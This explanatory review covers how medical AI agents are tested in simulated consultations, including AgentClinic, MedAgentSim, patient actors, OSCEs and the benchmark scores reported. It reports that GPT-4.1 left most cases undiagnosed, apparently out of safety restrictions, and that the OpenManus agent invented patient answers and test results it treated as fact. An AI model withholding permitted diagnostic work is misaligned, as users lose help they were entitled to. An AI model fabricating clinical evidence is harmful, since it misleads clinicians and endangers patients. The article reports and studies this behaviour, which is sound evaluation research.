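# Evaluating medical AI agents in simulated patient and clinician interactions

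## What is a simulated consultation, and why test medical AI in one?

A simulated consultation, or simulated encounter, is a staged medical visit in which an AI system or an actor plays at least one of three roles: the doctor, the patient, or the service that returns test results. Researchers use them to test medical AI agents, which are programs, built on large language models, that question a patient, order tests and reach a diagnosis or a plan. Medical schools have staged consultations for their students since the 1960s. Researchers began using them for AI much more recently, because they were no longer learning much from written exams. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024), which introduced an early simulated clinic, noted that the best score by a language model on written questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam rose from 38.1% in September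 2021 to 90.2% in November 2023. The later score is well above the human pass mark of about 60%, but few people concluded that the models were ready to see patients.

### One case, told twice

A static test is a written medical question that supplies all the relevant information at once. One such question describes a 55-year-old man in intensive care who has had sepsis, fevers and respiratory failure since an operation on his small bowel. A rash of small blisters has suddenly spread over his trunk and arms. The examining doctor finds him under tightly wrapped blankets and notes that the blisters stay intact under a light touch but break under firmer pressure. The diagnosis is miliaria crystallina, a harmless rash that appears when sweat cannot escape through blocked ducts. The fevers, blankets and fragile blisters that point to this diagnosis are all in the text.

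Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, turned the same case into a conversation. The man at first reports only a sudden rash with blisters on his chest and arms. The AI doctor asks his age and sex, how long he has had the rash, and whether he has been exposed to any new substances or surroundings. When he says he has just been in the hospital, it asks about new medicines. So far, no one has mentioned a fever or a blanket, and these details will emerge only if the AI doctor asks about them or examines him.

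Unlike a written question, a consultation requires the model acting as doctor to decide whether to seek the next useful fact from the patient or from an examination, and to phrase its questions so that the answers distinguish one possible disease from another. It also has to judge when it knows enough. If it stops too early, it may be guessing when it diagnoses an allergic rash, and if it goes on too long, it may delay treatment for a patient in intensive care. *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (2026) treats knowing when to stop as a separate skill, and searches for rules for when a model should keep asking and when it should answer.

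Unlike a clinic, exam questions also often list the right answer among four options. When Johri and colleagues removed the options, the accuracy of GPT-4, an older model from 2023, fell from 82.0% to 48.6% on the written cases. In conversation, also without options, its accuracy was 26.4%.

### The roles

An agent here is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model writes a message. The program delivers it to whoever should reply, adds the reply to the conversation, and runs the model again. Instructions at the start set the model's role.

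The **doctor agent** is the AI under test. It questions the patient, orders tests, and ends the encounter with a diagnosis or a plan.

The **patient agent** is a language model instructed to answer as the patient in a written case. It should use lay language and give only the information the doctor agent asks for.

The **measurement agent** holds the results of examinations and tests and returns them only on request, so a doctor agent that doesn't order a chest X-ray won't see the result.

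The **model judge** is a language model that scores the doctor agent's output against a checklist or the reference diagnosis, which the test counts as correct. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests, includes a version of AgentClinic in which the judge decides only whether the agent's diagnosis and the reference diagnosis describe the same disease. The reference diagnosis comes from an exam key, a published case or a hospital record.

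### What models lose when they have to ask

In four separate comparisons, every model that researchers tried did worse in conversation than on written questions. GPT-4 dropped from 82.0% to 62.7% in the study by Johri and colleagues, with the answer options left in. *AutoMedic* (2025) reports a drop for every model it tested on six sets of medical questions. Newer models also do worse in conversation. In *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Long, Bao and Wei, 2026), GPT-5 solved 97.5% of exam-based cases when given the full file and 78.0% when it had to collect the facts. On rare diseases, it fell from 75.0% to 37.0%.

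In *Hx2Dx*, the latest of the four comparisons, Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, once as a complete file and once as an encounter of at most 50 turns that opened with a one-sentence referral. The same evidence was available in both versions. Accuracy was 24.8 to 36.5 percentage points lower in the encounters, a difference they call the gathering loss. GPT-6 Luna did best on the complete files, at 83.9%, but fell to 47.4% in the encounters, where GLM 5.3 Flash led with 54.4%. These figures count partly correct answers, such as the right class of disease without the exact type. On exact diagnoses, GLM 5.3 Flash reached 36.6%. The results may understate what medical AI can do, because the journal prints unusual cases and the study left out the larger reasoning models.

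To test whether poor questioning explained the loss, Ravenda and colleagues took the transcripts of GLM 5.3 Flash's encounters, removed its diagnoses, and had the other models diagnose from what it had uncovered. Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 23.6% to 48.0%, and GPT-6 Luna's rose to 56.3%, about level with GLM 5.3 Flash itself. So a good part of the loss comes from the questions. GPT-6 Luna was still 27.6 points below its own score on the complete files, which Ravenda and colleagues attribute to facts that even the best questioner had missed. Some of that gap may also come from the dialogue format. Johri and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved from 62.7% to 66.9% when it received a one-paragraph summary of the same conversation, with no new facts. Long dialogues are harder to use than tidy paragraphs, at least for models of that generation, and a static test doesn't reveal that difficulty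 either.

Long and colleagues broke each case into single facts and counted the share that the doctor agent uncovered. Models that uncovered more facts generally made more correct diagnoses, but not always. On the exam-based cases, GPT-5 uncovered 31.3% of the facts and diagnosed 78.0% of the cases correctly, while Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, uncovered 43.5% and diagnosed 43.0% correctly. When Qwen2.5-7B asked the questions and GPT-5-mini did the reasoning, the pair averaged 58.2% across five sets of cases, compared with 51.5% when GPT-5-mini did both.

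Asking more questions or ordering more tests is not enough to get a case right. In the encounters Ravenda and colleagues ran, most models used slightly more turns and tests in the cases they got wrong. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 27B both used nearly all of their 50 turns, but GPT-6 Luna scored more than 20 points higher.

### Patient actors and the OSCE

The simulated consultation comes from the training of human doctors. According to *Standardized Patients in Medical Education*, Howard Barrows, a neurologist in Los Angeles, introduced what he called "programmed patients" in 1963, after students asked to practise before they touched anyone who was ill. A patient actor, someone who has learned to portray a case consistently, is professionally called a "standardized patient". Geoff Norman, a measurement specialist at McMaster University, coined that term to stress that the clinical problem would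 not vary from one student to the next, according to Hamilton, Molzahn and McLemore in *The Evolution From Standardized to Virtual Patients in Medical Education* (2024). A German position paper, *Minimum standards and development perspectives for the use of simulated patients*, avoids "patient actor" as too trivializing and reserves "standardized" for exams.

The best-known use of patient actors is the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which Ronald Harden and his colleagues developed in Scotland in the 1970s. In the traditional clinical exam, a student's mark depended heavily on which patient and examiners they got. In an OSCE, candidates move through a series of timed stations, many of them with a patient actor, and examiners score them on criteria set in advance. Because the patient and the marking are kept consistent, differences in marks depend more on the candidates'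 own performance. Designers of AI encounters borrow the format because, if every doctor agent meets the same patient agent with the same script, a difference in accuracy should come from the doctor agent.

Using people to play patients has drawbacks, though. Hamilton and colleagues list fatigue, performances that change over time, cost, and conditions that no healthy person can imitate. These drawbacks are a large part of the appeal of an AI patient, which doesn't tire and can repeat the same case thousands of times, but may not resemble a real patient.

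### Records

Real doctors also read a patient's electronic health record, the hospital's digital file of notes, test results, medicines, and staff orders. One way researchers use these records is to turn them into cases for simulated encounters. Many use MIMIC-IV, a public set of records from one academic centre in Boston, with names and other identifying details removed. Schmidgall and colleagues drew some of their cases from it. Such cases are less polished than exam questions. They also reflect the practices of a single hospital, and the measurement agent has no result to return for a test that the hospital's staff never ordered.

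The other way is to test the agent in a record sandbox, a copy of a hospital's record system that is cut off from real care. The agent can read data and place orders there, but an order for the wrong dose goes into a log and never reaches a pharmacy. A sandbox can test whether the agent finds the relevant result in a cluttered file and then carries out its own plan, which a chat with a patient agent cannot test.

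### From written question to unsupervised use

Evidence about a medical AI comes in steps, each closer to ordinary care than the one before.

| Step | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Static test | Knowledge, and reasoning over supplied facts | Very little |
| AI patient | Choosing questions, ordering tests, stopping | Computing time, and doubt about whether the patient agent behaves like a patient |
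| Patient actor | A human on the other side, who can mishear, hesitate or take offence | Training, hours of acting and marking, and so fewer cases |
| Supervised real patient | Real illness, with real consequences | Clinicians' time, ethical review and some risk; the supervisor's corrections also hide what the AI would have done alone |
| Unsupervised use | The results of the AI's own decisions | Harm can reach the patient before anyone notices |

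Testing with AI patients takes much less time than testing with human ones. Johri and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations in two to three days of computing, plus 15 to 16 hours of expert review. They estimate that using human patients and human markers would have taken about 500 hours of acting and 650 hours of marking, not counting recruitment.

The best-known check of whether cheaper tests predict the results of more expensive ones is discouraging. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine themselves in a written medical scenario and decide what was wrong and what to do. Three models from 2024, given the scenarios directly, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group that used web searches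 or whatever else they liked. When the researchers replaced the people with simulated users, the models scored higher than they had with humans, and the results were only weakly related to the human ones. The participants were neither ill nor trained as actors, so the study falls between two rows of the table, and newer models may well do better with the public. Even if they do, a simulation that misses a failure this large could miss another.

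People already use chatbots for health advice without supervision, before the earlier steps are complete. Surveys cited by Bean and colleagues suggest that one in six American adults consults a chatbot about health at least once a month.

### Takeover and intervention

A human can step into the AI's place for two quite different reasons.

In a human takeover, a person plays a role that an agent normally plays in the simulation. A nurse might play the man with the rash instead of the patient agent, or a physician might replace the doctor agent so that researchers can compare the two. Researchers choose this as part of the study design, so a takeover doesn't imply that the AI made a mistake.

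In a clinician intervention, a supervising clinician stops, corrects or replaces the AI during an encounter. For example, a dermatologist watching the doctor agent question the man with the rash might cut in because it is about to prescribe an allergy drug without having asked about fever. This is an intervention even if the man is a patient actor and the scene is a rehearsal, because the clinician was supervising the AI and judged that it should not carry on.

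The difference between takeovers and interventions matters most when someone counts them. A takeover happens when researchers put a person into a role, so the number of takeovers doesn't measure the AI's quality. Clinicians intervene when they see cause to step in, which makes the number of interventions useful evidence of the AI's quality, though it also depends partly on how cautious the clinician was. In an escalation, the AI itself hands the case, or one decision in it, to a clinician. An agent that escalates at the right moments should need fewer interventions.

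### Autonomy

A clinical AI's autonomy level is a grade that states which actions it may take and when a human must approve or can override them. The same doctor agent has little autonomy if it drafts a list of possible diagnoses for a physician to read, more if it orders a blood test unless the physician objects, and still more if it prescribes without supervision. Its accuracy could be the same in all three cases. A company may let a weak agent advise patients alone, even if a hospital limits a very accurate one to drafting.

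## How is a simulated clinic built?

AgentClinic, a simulated clinic built by Schmidgall and colleagues, is a good example because it has few parts and most of its cases are public. It has a doctor agent, a patient agent, a measurement agent and a model judge called the moderator. One model can play several of these roles if the program gives it separate instructions and separate case information for each.

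### From exam question to case file

Schmidgall and colleagues based their simulated patients on existing cases. They took 215 from MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam, and 120 illustrated cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, drawn at random from 932. They also used cases from MIMIC-IV and exam questions in nine specialties, and included translations into six languages.

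An exam question is one block of prose, so someone has to sort its contents before different agents can be given different parts. GPT-4 first drafted a file for each question, putting the facts into labelled fields on a template based on the OSCE, and the researchers then checked every file by hand. GPT-4 also translated the cases, and native speakers, who were not required to have medical training, corrected the translations.

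Mistakes at this stage do more damage than they would in a written exam. If GPT-4 omits a finding from the file, no doctor agent can uncover it, however good its questions are. The patient agent may also reveal the diagnosis in its first reply if the patient's history mistakenly includes it.

### Who knows what

The man in intensive care with the sudden rash shows how the division works. His case would split up roughly like this in AgentClinic:

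| Part of the file | Who receives it | What it holds in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Doctor agent | Assess a man with a sudden, blistering rash |
| History and symptoms | Patient agent | He is 55, recently had an operation on his small bowel, and has a new rash on his trunk and arms |
| Examination and test results | Measurement agent | He has a fever and lies under tightly wrapped blankets; the blisters stay intact under a light touch and break under firmer pressure |
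| Correct diagnosis | Model judge | Miliaria crystallina |

The patient agent is not given the diagnosis, so it can't reveal it. The judge is a language model that may answer only yes or no to whether the doctor agent's diagnosis is correct. Doctor agents phrase their conclusions in many ways, and a language model can accept "PE" for pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung), which a word-for-word comparison would mark wrong. But only the diagnosis is scored, so good questions earn no credit and a lucky guess scores as much as a careful work-up.

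Some facts could go to more than one agent, and the choice affects how hard the case is. The blankets are in the measurement agent's part because the examining doctor noticed them, so the doctor agent has to ask for an examination to learn about them. If they were in the patient's part, the doctor agent could learn about them by asking the patient whether he had been too warm.

The file also can't contain a result for every test a doctor might order. Schmidgall and colleagues tell the measurement agent it can report normal readings when the file has no entry. This default is sensible for a healthy organ, but it can be badly wrong. The man with the rash has sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and the exam question gives no blood count. A doctor agent that orders one could get a normal result and then have good reason to doubt that he has an infection.

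Since the measurement agent is a language model, it can also make up a result or leave part of one out. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest replacing it with a database. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach in a newer simulated clinic. The doctor agent there has to use software tools, and many of the 140 tools across all the cases look up stored findings. A tool may still return a default value when a case has no entry for it.

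### An encounter, step by step

In an invented encounter with the man, the program gives the doctor agent its objective and a budget of 20 interactions. The doctor agent asks when the rash began, and the patient agent answers that it came up suddenly, on his chest and arms. One message from the doctor agent and one reply make up one interaction, so 19 are left.

The doctor agent then asks about new medicines. The man says the nurses have given him several since his operation, but he doesn't know the drugs' names. The answer is believable, but nothing in his file supports it. The patient agent has to improvise whenever a question goes beyond the case, and here its improvised answer makes a drug allergy look more likely.

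Next, the doctor agent asks for his temperature. The program passes the request to the measurement agent, which reports a fever. Test requests count towards the budget, as questions do. In its fourth interaction, the doctor agent asks for a skin examination, and the result mentions the blankets and the fragile blisters.

The agent now has the information it needs to make the diagnosis. The judge will accept miliaria crystallina, but not an allergic rash, which the agent might answer if it still suspects the medicines. The agent could also use its other 16 interactions to request blood tests that aren't in the file. After the last interaction it has to give a diagnosis, and it fails the case if it asks another question instead.

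*AI Hospital* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar clinic built from Chinese medical records. It uses video game terms, with the doctor as the player and the patient and an examiner as computer-controlled characters. The main difference from AgentClinic is that it scores the symptoms the doctor agent collects, the examinations it recommends and its diagnosis separately, so a model that guesses the diagnosis correctly after two questions would still do badly on the first two scores. Letting several doctor agents discuss cases on which they disagreed helped, but the models tested, including GPT-4, still did much worse in the encounters than when they had all the information from the start.

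### What the models scored

The preprint compared seven language models as doctors, with GPT-4 playing the patient. For the version published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2026, Schmidgall and colleagues added four models trained for medicine and three human physicians, who worked under the same instructions and limits. They left the older scores unchanged, so the models in the 2026 article date from 2023 and 2024.

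| Doctor | Exam-based cases | MIMIC-IV cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1% | 42.9% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B (added in 2026) | 58.3% | 38.1% |
| Three physicians (added in 2026) | 54% | – |
| GPT-4 | 51.6% | 34.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.1% | 29.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.6% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34.2% | 24.0% |
| MedLlama3-8B (added in 2026) | 31.4% | 29.7% |
| Meditron-70B (added in 2026) | 29.1% | 25.5% |
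| PMC-Llama-7B (added in 2026) | 23.6% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 19.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.5% | 13.5% |

The table includes only three physicians, too few to show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than a physician. Their average has a margin of error of 28.5 points either way, and every model except the bottom three falls within that range.

Scores on the written versions of the same questions only weakly predicted these results, and some models' accuracy fell to less than a tenth of their written accuracy. Schmidgall and colleagues point out that licensing exam scores likewise poorly predict how young doctors later perform on the ward.

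Llama 3's low score doesn't seem to come mainly from a lack of medical knowledge. Schmidgall and colleagues gave the doctor agents various aids, such as access to textbooks, an instruction to reflect on their reasoning, and a notebook they could carry from one patient to the next. With either the notebook or reflection, Llama 3 reached 41.1%, roughly double its usual score. Neither aid supplies a medical textbook, so the model probably had medical knowledge that it wasn't using. GPT-3.5, however, got worse with every aid.

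The notebook makes the test easier than real practice in one respect. After each case, the program compares the agent's answer with the reference diagnosis, and if the answer was right, the agent writes down what worked. Doctors in a real clinic often wait weeks to learn whether they were right, and sometimes never find out.

The 2026 version also includes a count of how many relevant facts GPT-4 uncovered in a sample of the exam-based cases. GPT-4 found 67% on average, with 72% in the cases it diagnosed correctly and 63% in those it got wrong. Finding more facts went with better diagnoses, but the difference was small, and GPT-4 had usually found most of the relevant facts even when its diagnosis was wrong.

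For the illustrated cases, the researchers either gave the doctor agent the picture at the start or made it request the picture. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 37.2% when given the picture and 35.4% when it had to request it, and the other three models also lost about two points, so having to request an obvious test made little difference. When GPT-4 was given the picture at the start and still got the case wrong, its answer was among the journal's multiple-choice options, which it had not been shown, 60% of the time, so even its wrong answers were often the right sort of disease.

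### How the clinic changes the score

A score in AgentClinic belongs to the doctor agent and the clinic together. The clearest evidence is what happened when Schmidgall and colleagues changed the budget and left everything else alone. These are GPT-4's results on the exam-based cases:

| Interactions allowed | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 25% | 38% | 52% | 48% | 43% |

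GPT-4 lost more than half its score when the budget fell from 20 interactions to 10, partly because it often ran out of interactions before giving a diagnosis. A model that tracked how many interactions it had left and made its best guess at the end would lose less, even if it knew no more medicine. The score also fell when the budget rose above 20, which Schmidgall and colleagues attribute to the longer text the model had to read.

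Newer models don't seem to have trouble with longer encounters. Fang and colleagues raised their usual limit of 32 steps to 45, then 60, and then removed it, but kept the number of exchanges with the patient at ten. Under these four settings, in that order, GPT-6 Astra passed 28%, 34%, 32% and 36% of cases, and Claude Opus 5 passed 34%, 36%, 40% and 38%. With only 50 cases, each worth two percentage points, the small differences mean little, but neither model did worse without a limit than with the usual one.

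The model that plays the patient may also matter. With GPT-4 as the doctor, the score was 52% when GPT-4 also played the patient, 48% when GPT-3.5 did and 46% when Mixtral did. Judging from the transcripts, this may be because some patient models volunteer more information, which makes the doctor's job easier. When asked about muscle twitching, a GPT-3.5 patient said only that it had not had any twitching or cramps, while a GPT-4 patient volunteered two colds in a row and a stomach bug when asked about recent infections.

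On their project page, Schmidgall and colleagues call the choice of patient model a significant factor, but their results support this only weakly. With 215 cases, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.4 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of almost 5 points. Gaps of four and six points could easily be due to chance, but chance could not explain the 27 points GPT-4 lost when its budget was halved. The runs used the same cases, so a paired comparison would be somewhat more precise than this rough calculation. As a doctor, GPT-3.5 scored just one point higher when its patient was GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5.

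Schmidgall and colleagues wonder whether two copies of one model communicate unusually well, which would favour a doctor agent that runs on the same model as the patient. They recommend testing each doctor agent with several patient models. Fang and colleagues did this with eight doctor models and four patient models on 50 cases, and found that the doctors' ranking stayed fairly stable. But all the scores can rise or fall without changing the ranking, so it is still unsafe to compare percentages from different clinics.

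Language affected scores much more than the patient model did. GPT-4 scored 40.2% in English and 11.2% in Chinese, and GPT-4o fell from 35.5% in English to 3.7% in Korean. The whole encounter took place in the new language, so awkward speech from the patient agent may have contributed to the drop. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 48.4% over the seven languages, more than twice the average of any other model, which suggests the cases were still solvable.

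### Instructed bias

Schmidgall and colleagues also used AgentClinic to study bias, by writing 23 biases into the agents' instructions. Some are cognitive biases, which distort reasoning. A doctor agent might be told that it recently saw someone with similar symptoms who had a certain disease, or a patient agent might be told that it has searched the internet and believes it has cancer. Others are implicit biases, which concern groups of people. One patient agent is told that it has learned its doctor's sexual orientation and no longer trusts the doctor's judgment.

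The effect on GPT-4 was small. Its accuracy fell from 52% to 48% on average when the patient had a cognitive bias, and by less than two points in the other conditions. Mixtral dropped from 37% to 29% when the doctor had a cognitive bias. In the transcripts, Mixtral sometimes fixated on the recent diagnosis and ignored symptoms that came up later, or was reluctant to order necessary tests for patients of a particular race.

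GPT-4's good result is hard to interpret, because the test can measure a bias's effect on accuracy only if the model acts out that bias. In the runs on gender bias, GPT-4 openly refused to follow the instruction in 25 of 215 dialogues, and it may have ignored the instruction without saying so in others. Schmidgall and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that GPT-4 may still have the biases it refuses to act out. They suggest that Mixtral is a better model for such studies because it follows the instruction.

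Mixtral's larger drop is still hard to interpret because it came from a model following an instruction to reason badly, which a hospital would be unlikely to give. To test whether a model is biased without being told to be, researchers would have to leave the doctor agent's instructions alone and change only the patient, for instance by giving a man and a woman the same symptoms.

After each encounter, the patient agent also rated, from 1 to 10, its confidence in the doctor's assessment, how likely it was to follow the treatment, and how likely it was to come back. Biased patients often gave much lower ratings even when the diagnosis was as accurate as without the bias. Patients who had diagnosed themselves, for example, reported 4.7 points less confidence. But an instruction to distrust the doctor still applies when the patient agent gives its ratings, so a low rating may show only that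 the agent followed the instruction.

### How real it looked to clinicians

Three clinicians read 20 complete dialogues and rated them from 1 to 10. Their average ratings for realism were 6.2 for the doctor agent, 6.7 for the patient agent and 6.3 for the measurement agent. They rated the doctor agent's empathy 5.8 on average.

Their comments are more useful than the averages. The doctor agent opened badly, going straight to the symptoms without an inviting first question. It also made basic errors and sometimes stuck to one diagnosis. The patient agent talked too much and repeated questions back. The measurement agent sometimes returned only some of a test's results, such as two values from a full blood count.

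The ratings come from a small panel whose initials match those of three of the article's authors, so the raters were probably sympathetic. But they found the clinic only moderately realistic, which makes the ratings hard to dismiss as promotion. The 20 dialogues were all in English, and they are too few to show whether simulated patients in general behave like real ones.

### Newer models in AgentClinic and similar clinics

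The closest thing to an update is *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026), which tested models from 2025 in AgentClinic itself. On the exam-based cases, Llama-4 scored 51.4%, Qwen-3 37.4% and GPT-4.1 only 1.4%. MedGemma, a model trained for medicine, never reached a diagnosis.

GPT-4.1 mostly failed to commit to a diagnosis in AgentClinic, though it did not lack medical knowledge. It scored 28.8% on a separate set of 862 hard written questions, the highest of the models that Liu and colleagues tested individually. In AgentClinic's illustrated cases, it ended 93.3% of its encounters without a diagnosis when it had the image from the start. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model's safety restrictions. They usefully counted unanswered cases separately from wrong ones, because an accuracy of 1.4% alone would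 suggest that the model lacked medical knowledge.

OpenManus, a program that lets Llama-4 plan, search the web and run code during the encounter, reached 60.3% when instructed to act as a physician's assistant and use its tools. The gain over Llama-4 alone was not statistically significant, and each case took almost twelve times as much text. The score is not strictly comparable with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 62.1%, because GPT-4o-mini played the patient, the laboratory and the judge this time.

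Liu and colleagues found a more serious problem when they read the reasoning behind OpenManus's messages. The agent often asked a question and then assumed an answer the patient had never given, or made up a result for a test it hadn't ordered. The original version did so in 97.2% of the exam-based cases. A filter caught most of these made-up answers and results before they could mislead anyone, but in 69.6% of cases the agent still treated at least one as fact. Better instructions and more use of tools lowered that share to 36.0%.

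Dividing up the case doesn't guarantee that the doctor agent works from evidence, because the program controls what the agent can read but can't stop it from inventing the rest. Surprisingly, the inventions had no significant effect on accuracy. Liu and colleagues suggest that they may have prompted the agent to look for more information. The agent may also have guessed what a typical patient would say, and exam cases are full of typical patients.

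Models of about the same age get middling scores in other simulated clinics. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) describes a clinic where the agent must choose examinations before making a diagnosis, and reports scores of 47.2% for GPT-4o and 57.5% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Both models stopped after fewer than four turns on average, and they recommended only 28% and 37%, respectively, of the examinations on the reference list.

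In *MeDxAgent* (2026), Grok-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each correctly diagnosed 51.5% of cases in conversation, compared with 47.1% for GPT-4o. Accuracy varied far more with the source of the cases than with the model; DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 26.3% on one of the five case sets and 65.8% on another. Splitting the doctor's work among cooperating agents raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 57.4%, and the agent that summarized the conversation helped most. Johri and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4 improved after reading a summary of its own dialogue.

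The newest models have been tested in the clinic that Fang and colleagues built. Thirty-five clinicians from Canada and China helped write its 333 cases, which avoids a weakness of AgentClinic, whose cases come from exam questions that models may have seen during training. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both diagnosed 90.7% of the cases correctly, GPT-6 Astra 87.4%, and GPT-4o 66.4%. Because all four models saw the same patients under the same rules, these results are much better evidence of progress than any comparison with AgentClinic's old scores.

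Fang and colleagues pass a doctor agent on a case only if it makes the correct diagnosis, raises every topic and takes every action that clinicians marked as necessary, and respects any limits they set on those actions. Claude Opus 5 passed the most cases of any model, but only 29.4%. Some failures may be harmless, since good doctors disagree about which questions are essential, but a model that names the right disease in nine out of ten cases often leaves out something a clinician wanted done.

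One recent model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, did poorly even on diagnosis, getting 29.4% right. Poor questioning can't fully explain this, because it raised 87.8% of the necessary topics. Skipped actions can't fully explain it either. DeepSeek-v4-pro took all the required actions in 13.8% of cases, while GPT-5.3-codex did so in only 8.7% and still got 84.4% of diagnoses right. DeepSeek-v4-pro may simply have had trouble using the software, as GPT-4.1 seems to have had with AgentClinic.

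Fang and colleagues also gave some of the models a written version of each case, and the results only partly matched the usual finding that models do worse in conversation. DeepSeek-v4-pro scored 34.5 points lower when it had to run the encounter itself, but GPT-5.4 scored 12.9 points higher. The written version contained what a patient would report at intake, such as symptoms, medicines and family history, but apparently no test results. GPT-5.4 could order tests in the encounter, and it seems to have used them well.

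## What happens when a human takes over a simulated role?

Language models usually play all the roles in simulated clinics like AgentClinic. *MedAgentSim* (Almansoori, Kumar and Cholakkal, 2025) lets a person play one of them instead. Like AgentClinic, it has doctor, patient and measurement agents, but it looks like a simple video game in which the patient agent walks into a hospital, finds the examination room and describes its symptoms.

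MedAgentSim has three modes. In generation mode, the patient agent invents an illness with symptoms and test results, and the doctor agent has to uncover it. Researchers can generate as many cases as they like, but no exam key or hospital record confirms that the symptoms fit the disease. In dataset mode, the patient agent answers from a written case. The accuracy scores below come from such cases. In control mode, a person plays the doctor or the patient, and an AI plays the other role.

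### From conversation to diagnosis

The doctor agent begins by questioning the patient and ordering tests, much as in AgentClinic. When it is ready to make a diagnosis, the program searches two stores of past cases for the most similar ones. One store holds whole conversations that ended in a correct diagnosis, and the other holds lessons from cases that the agent got wrong at first and then corrected. The program adds what it finds to the current conversation. Several doctor agents then reason through the case step by step and each propose a diagnosis, and the final diagnosis is chosen by majority vote.

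The program then compares the result with the reference diagnosis. If the diagnosis is right, the program adds the conversation to the store of solved cases. If it is wrong, the agent reflects on its mistake and tries again. The program keeps the lesson if the second answer is right and discards the case if it isn't. Like AgentClinic's notebook, this method depends on feedback after every case.

LLaMA 3.3, a model from 2024, correctly diagnosed 54.7% of 106 exam-based cases in a basic clinic modelled on AgentClinic, and 70.8% in the full version of MedAgentSim. To see where the gain came from, Almansoori and colleagues added the parts one at a time, and did the same with a smaller model, Mistral 24B:

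| Parts in use | LLaMA 3.3 | Mistral 24B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic clinic | 54.7% (58 cases) | 45.3% (48 cases) |
| + measurement | 59.4% (63) | 47.2% (50) |
| + stored cases | 65.1% (69) | 51.9% (55) |
| + step-by-step reasoning | 68.9% (73) | 52.8% (56) |
| + voting | 70.8% (75) | 53.8% (57) |

The stored cases helped both models most, accounting for six of LLaMA 3.3's 17 extra correct diagnoses and five of Mistral's nine. Voting added only one or two correct diagnoses, which could easily be chance. The researchers tried only one order, so voting might have helped more if it had come earlier. The measurement step's contribution is also unclear, because Almansoori and colleagues describe the basic clinic as already having a measurement agent.

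LLaMA 3.3 improved far more on 288 cases from MIMIC-IV, from 36.8% to 79.5%, and GPT-4o also gained about 41 points. Almansoori and colleagues didn't add the parts one at a time on these cases, so the source of the gain is unknown. The stores may have contained very similar patients, since all the records come from one hospital, where many patients may have the same disease and similar notes. If the agent has already solved two cases of pancreatitis, the program may show it both conversations, with their diagnoses, when a third such patient arrives.

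This is still an open question, because Almansoori and colleagues don't report how similar the stored cases were. Running the MIMIC-IV cases with empty stores would help answer it. Doctors also learn by recognizing patients like those they have seen before, so a gain from similar cases would be legitimate, but it might disappear in a hospital with different patients.

A peer reviewer of Almansoori and colleagues' paper raised another concern, that errors in the stores could spread without a clinician noticing. The program adds to them any conversation that ends in the right diagnosis, even if the agent reasoned badly.

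### Can doctors spot the human?

To test how realistic the clinic was, Almansoori and colleagues replaced one agent with a person and showed clips of the encounters to two doctors. The doctors had to say which role the human was playing, if any. They saw four clips, one of which had no human in it:

| Clip | Role played by a human | Doctor 1's answer | Doctor 2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None (correct) | Patient |
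| 2 | Doctor | Patient | None |
| 3 | Measurement agent | Measurement agent (correct) | Patient |
| 4 | Patient | Doctor | Patient (correct) |

The doctors were right in three of eight judgments and wrong in five. Almansoori and colleagues emphasize this 62.5% failure rate and take it as a sign of "high behavioral realism".

But the study is too small to show much either way. With four possible answers, someone who guessed every time would get two of eight right on average, and at least three right about 32% of the time. A doctor who could identify the human half the time would also get three or fewer right about 36% of the time. Telling these two apart with reasonable confidence would take roughly 25 independent judgments. Doctor 2 answered "patient" for three of the four clips and was right once.

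Almansoori and colleagues also report that the doctors mistook AI agents for humans 41.7% of the time, which doesn't match the doctors' answers. The doctors named an AI as the human in four of their eight answers, which is 50%, or 22% if every AI role in every clip counts separately.

If viewers fail to spot the human, even a larger study of the same kind would not show whether this is because the AI agents are lifelike or because the human sounds like a machine. Someone playing the measurement agent, for example, has little opportunity to sound human when reporting a blood count.

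When reviewers asked for more clinical validation, Almansoori and colleagues replied that they were planning a small pilot with clinicians, and that experts could use control mode "either to test the system or to be tested themselves". These two purposes require different experiments, even if the software is the same.

### A human doctor as a baseline

A doctor agent's score of 70.8% means little unless we know how a human doctor would do on the same cases. The obvious way to find out is to have a human doctor take the agent's place, with the same patients, information, limits on time and questions, and marking. Ideally, neither the patient nor the markers should know whether the doctor is human.

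*A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026) came close to this design. An AI and 17 practising audiologists questioned the same AI patient in 58 cases, about half in Chinese and half in English. After the researchers removed anything from the transcripts that identified the source, two audiologists marked each one on a 21-item checklist. The AI averaged 4.30 out of 5 and the humans 2.96, and the AI scored higher in every case.

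The AI was better prepared, though. During development, it practised on 73 other cases with an AI patient, and a program scored each attempt on the same 21-item checklist. The developers then turned the feedback into 19 rules for the AI to follow. Working audiologists had probably not practised for that checklist. The AI's biggest lead on a single item, 1.92 points, was for encouraging the patient and providing a written plan, and an AI can write a long plan in seconds.

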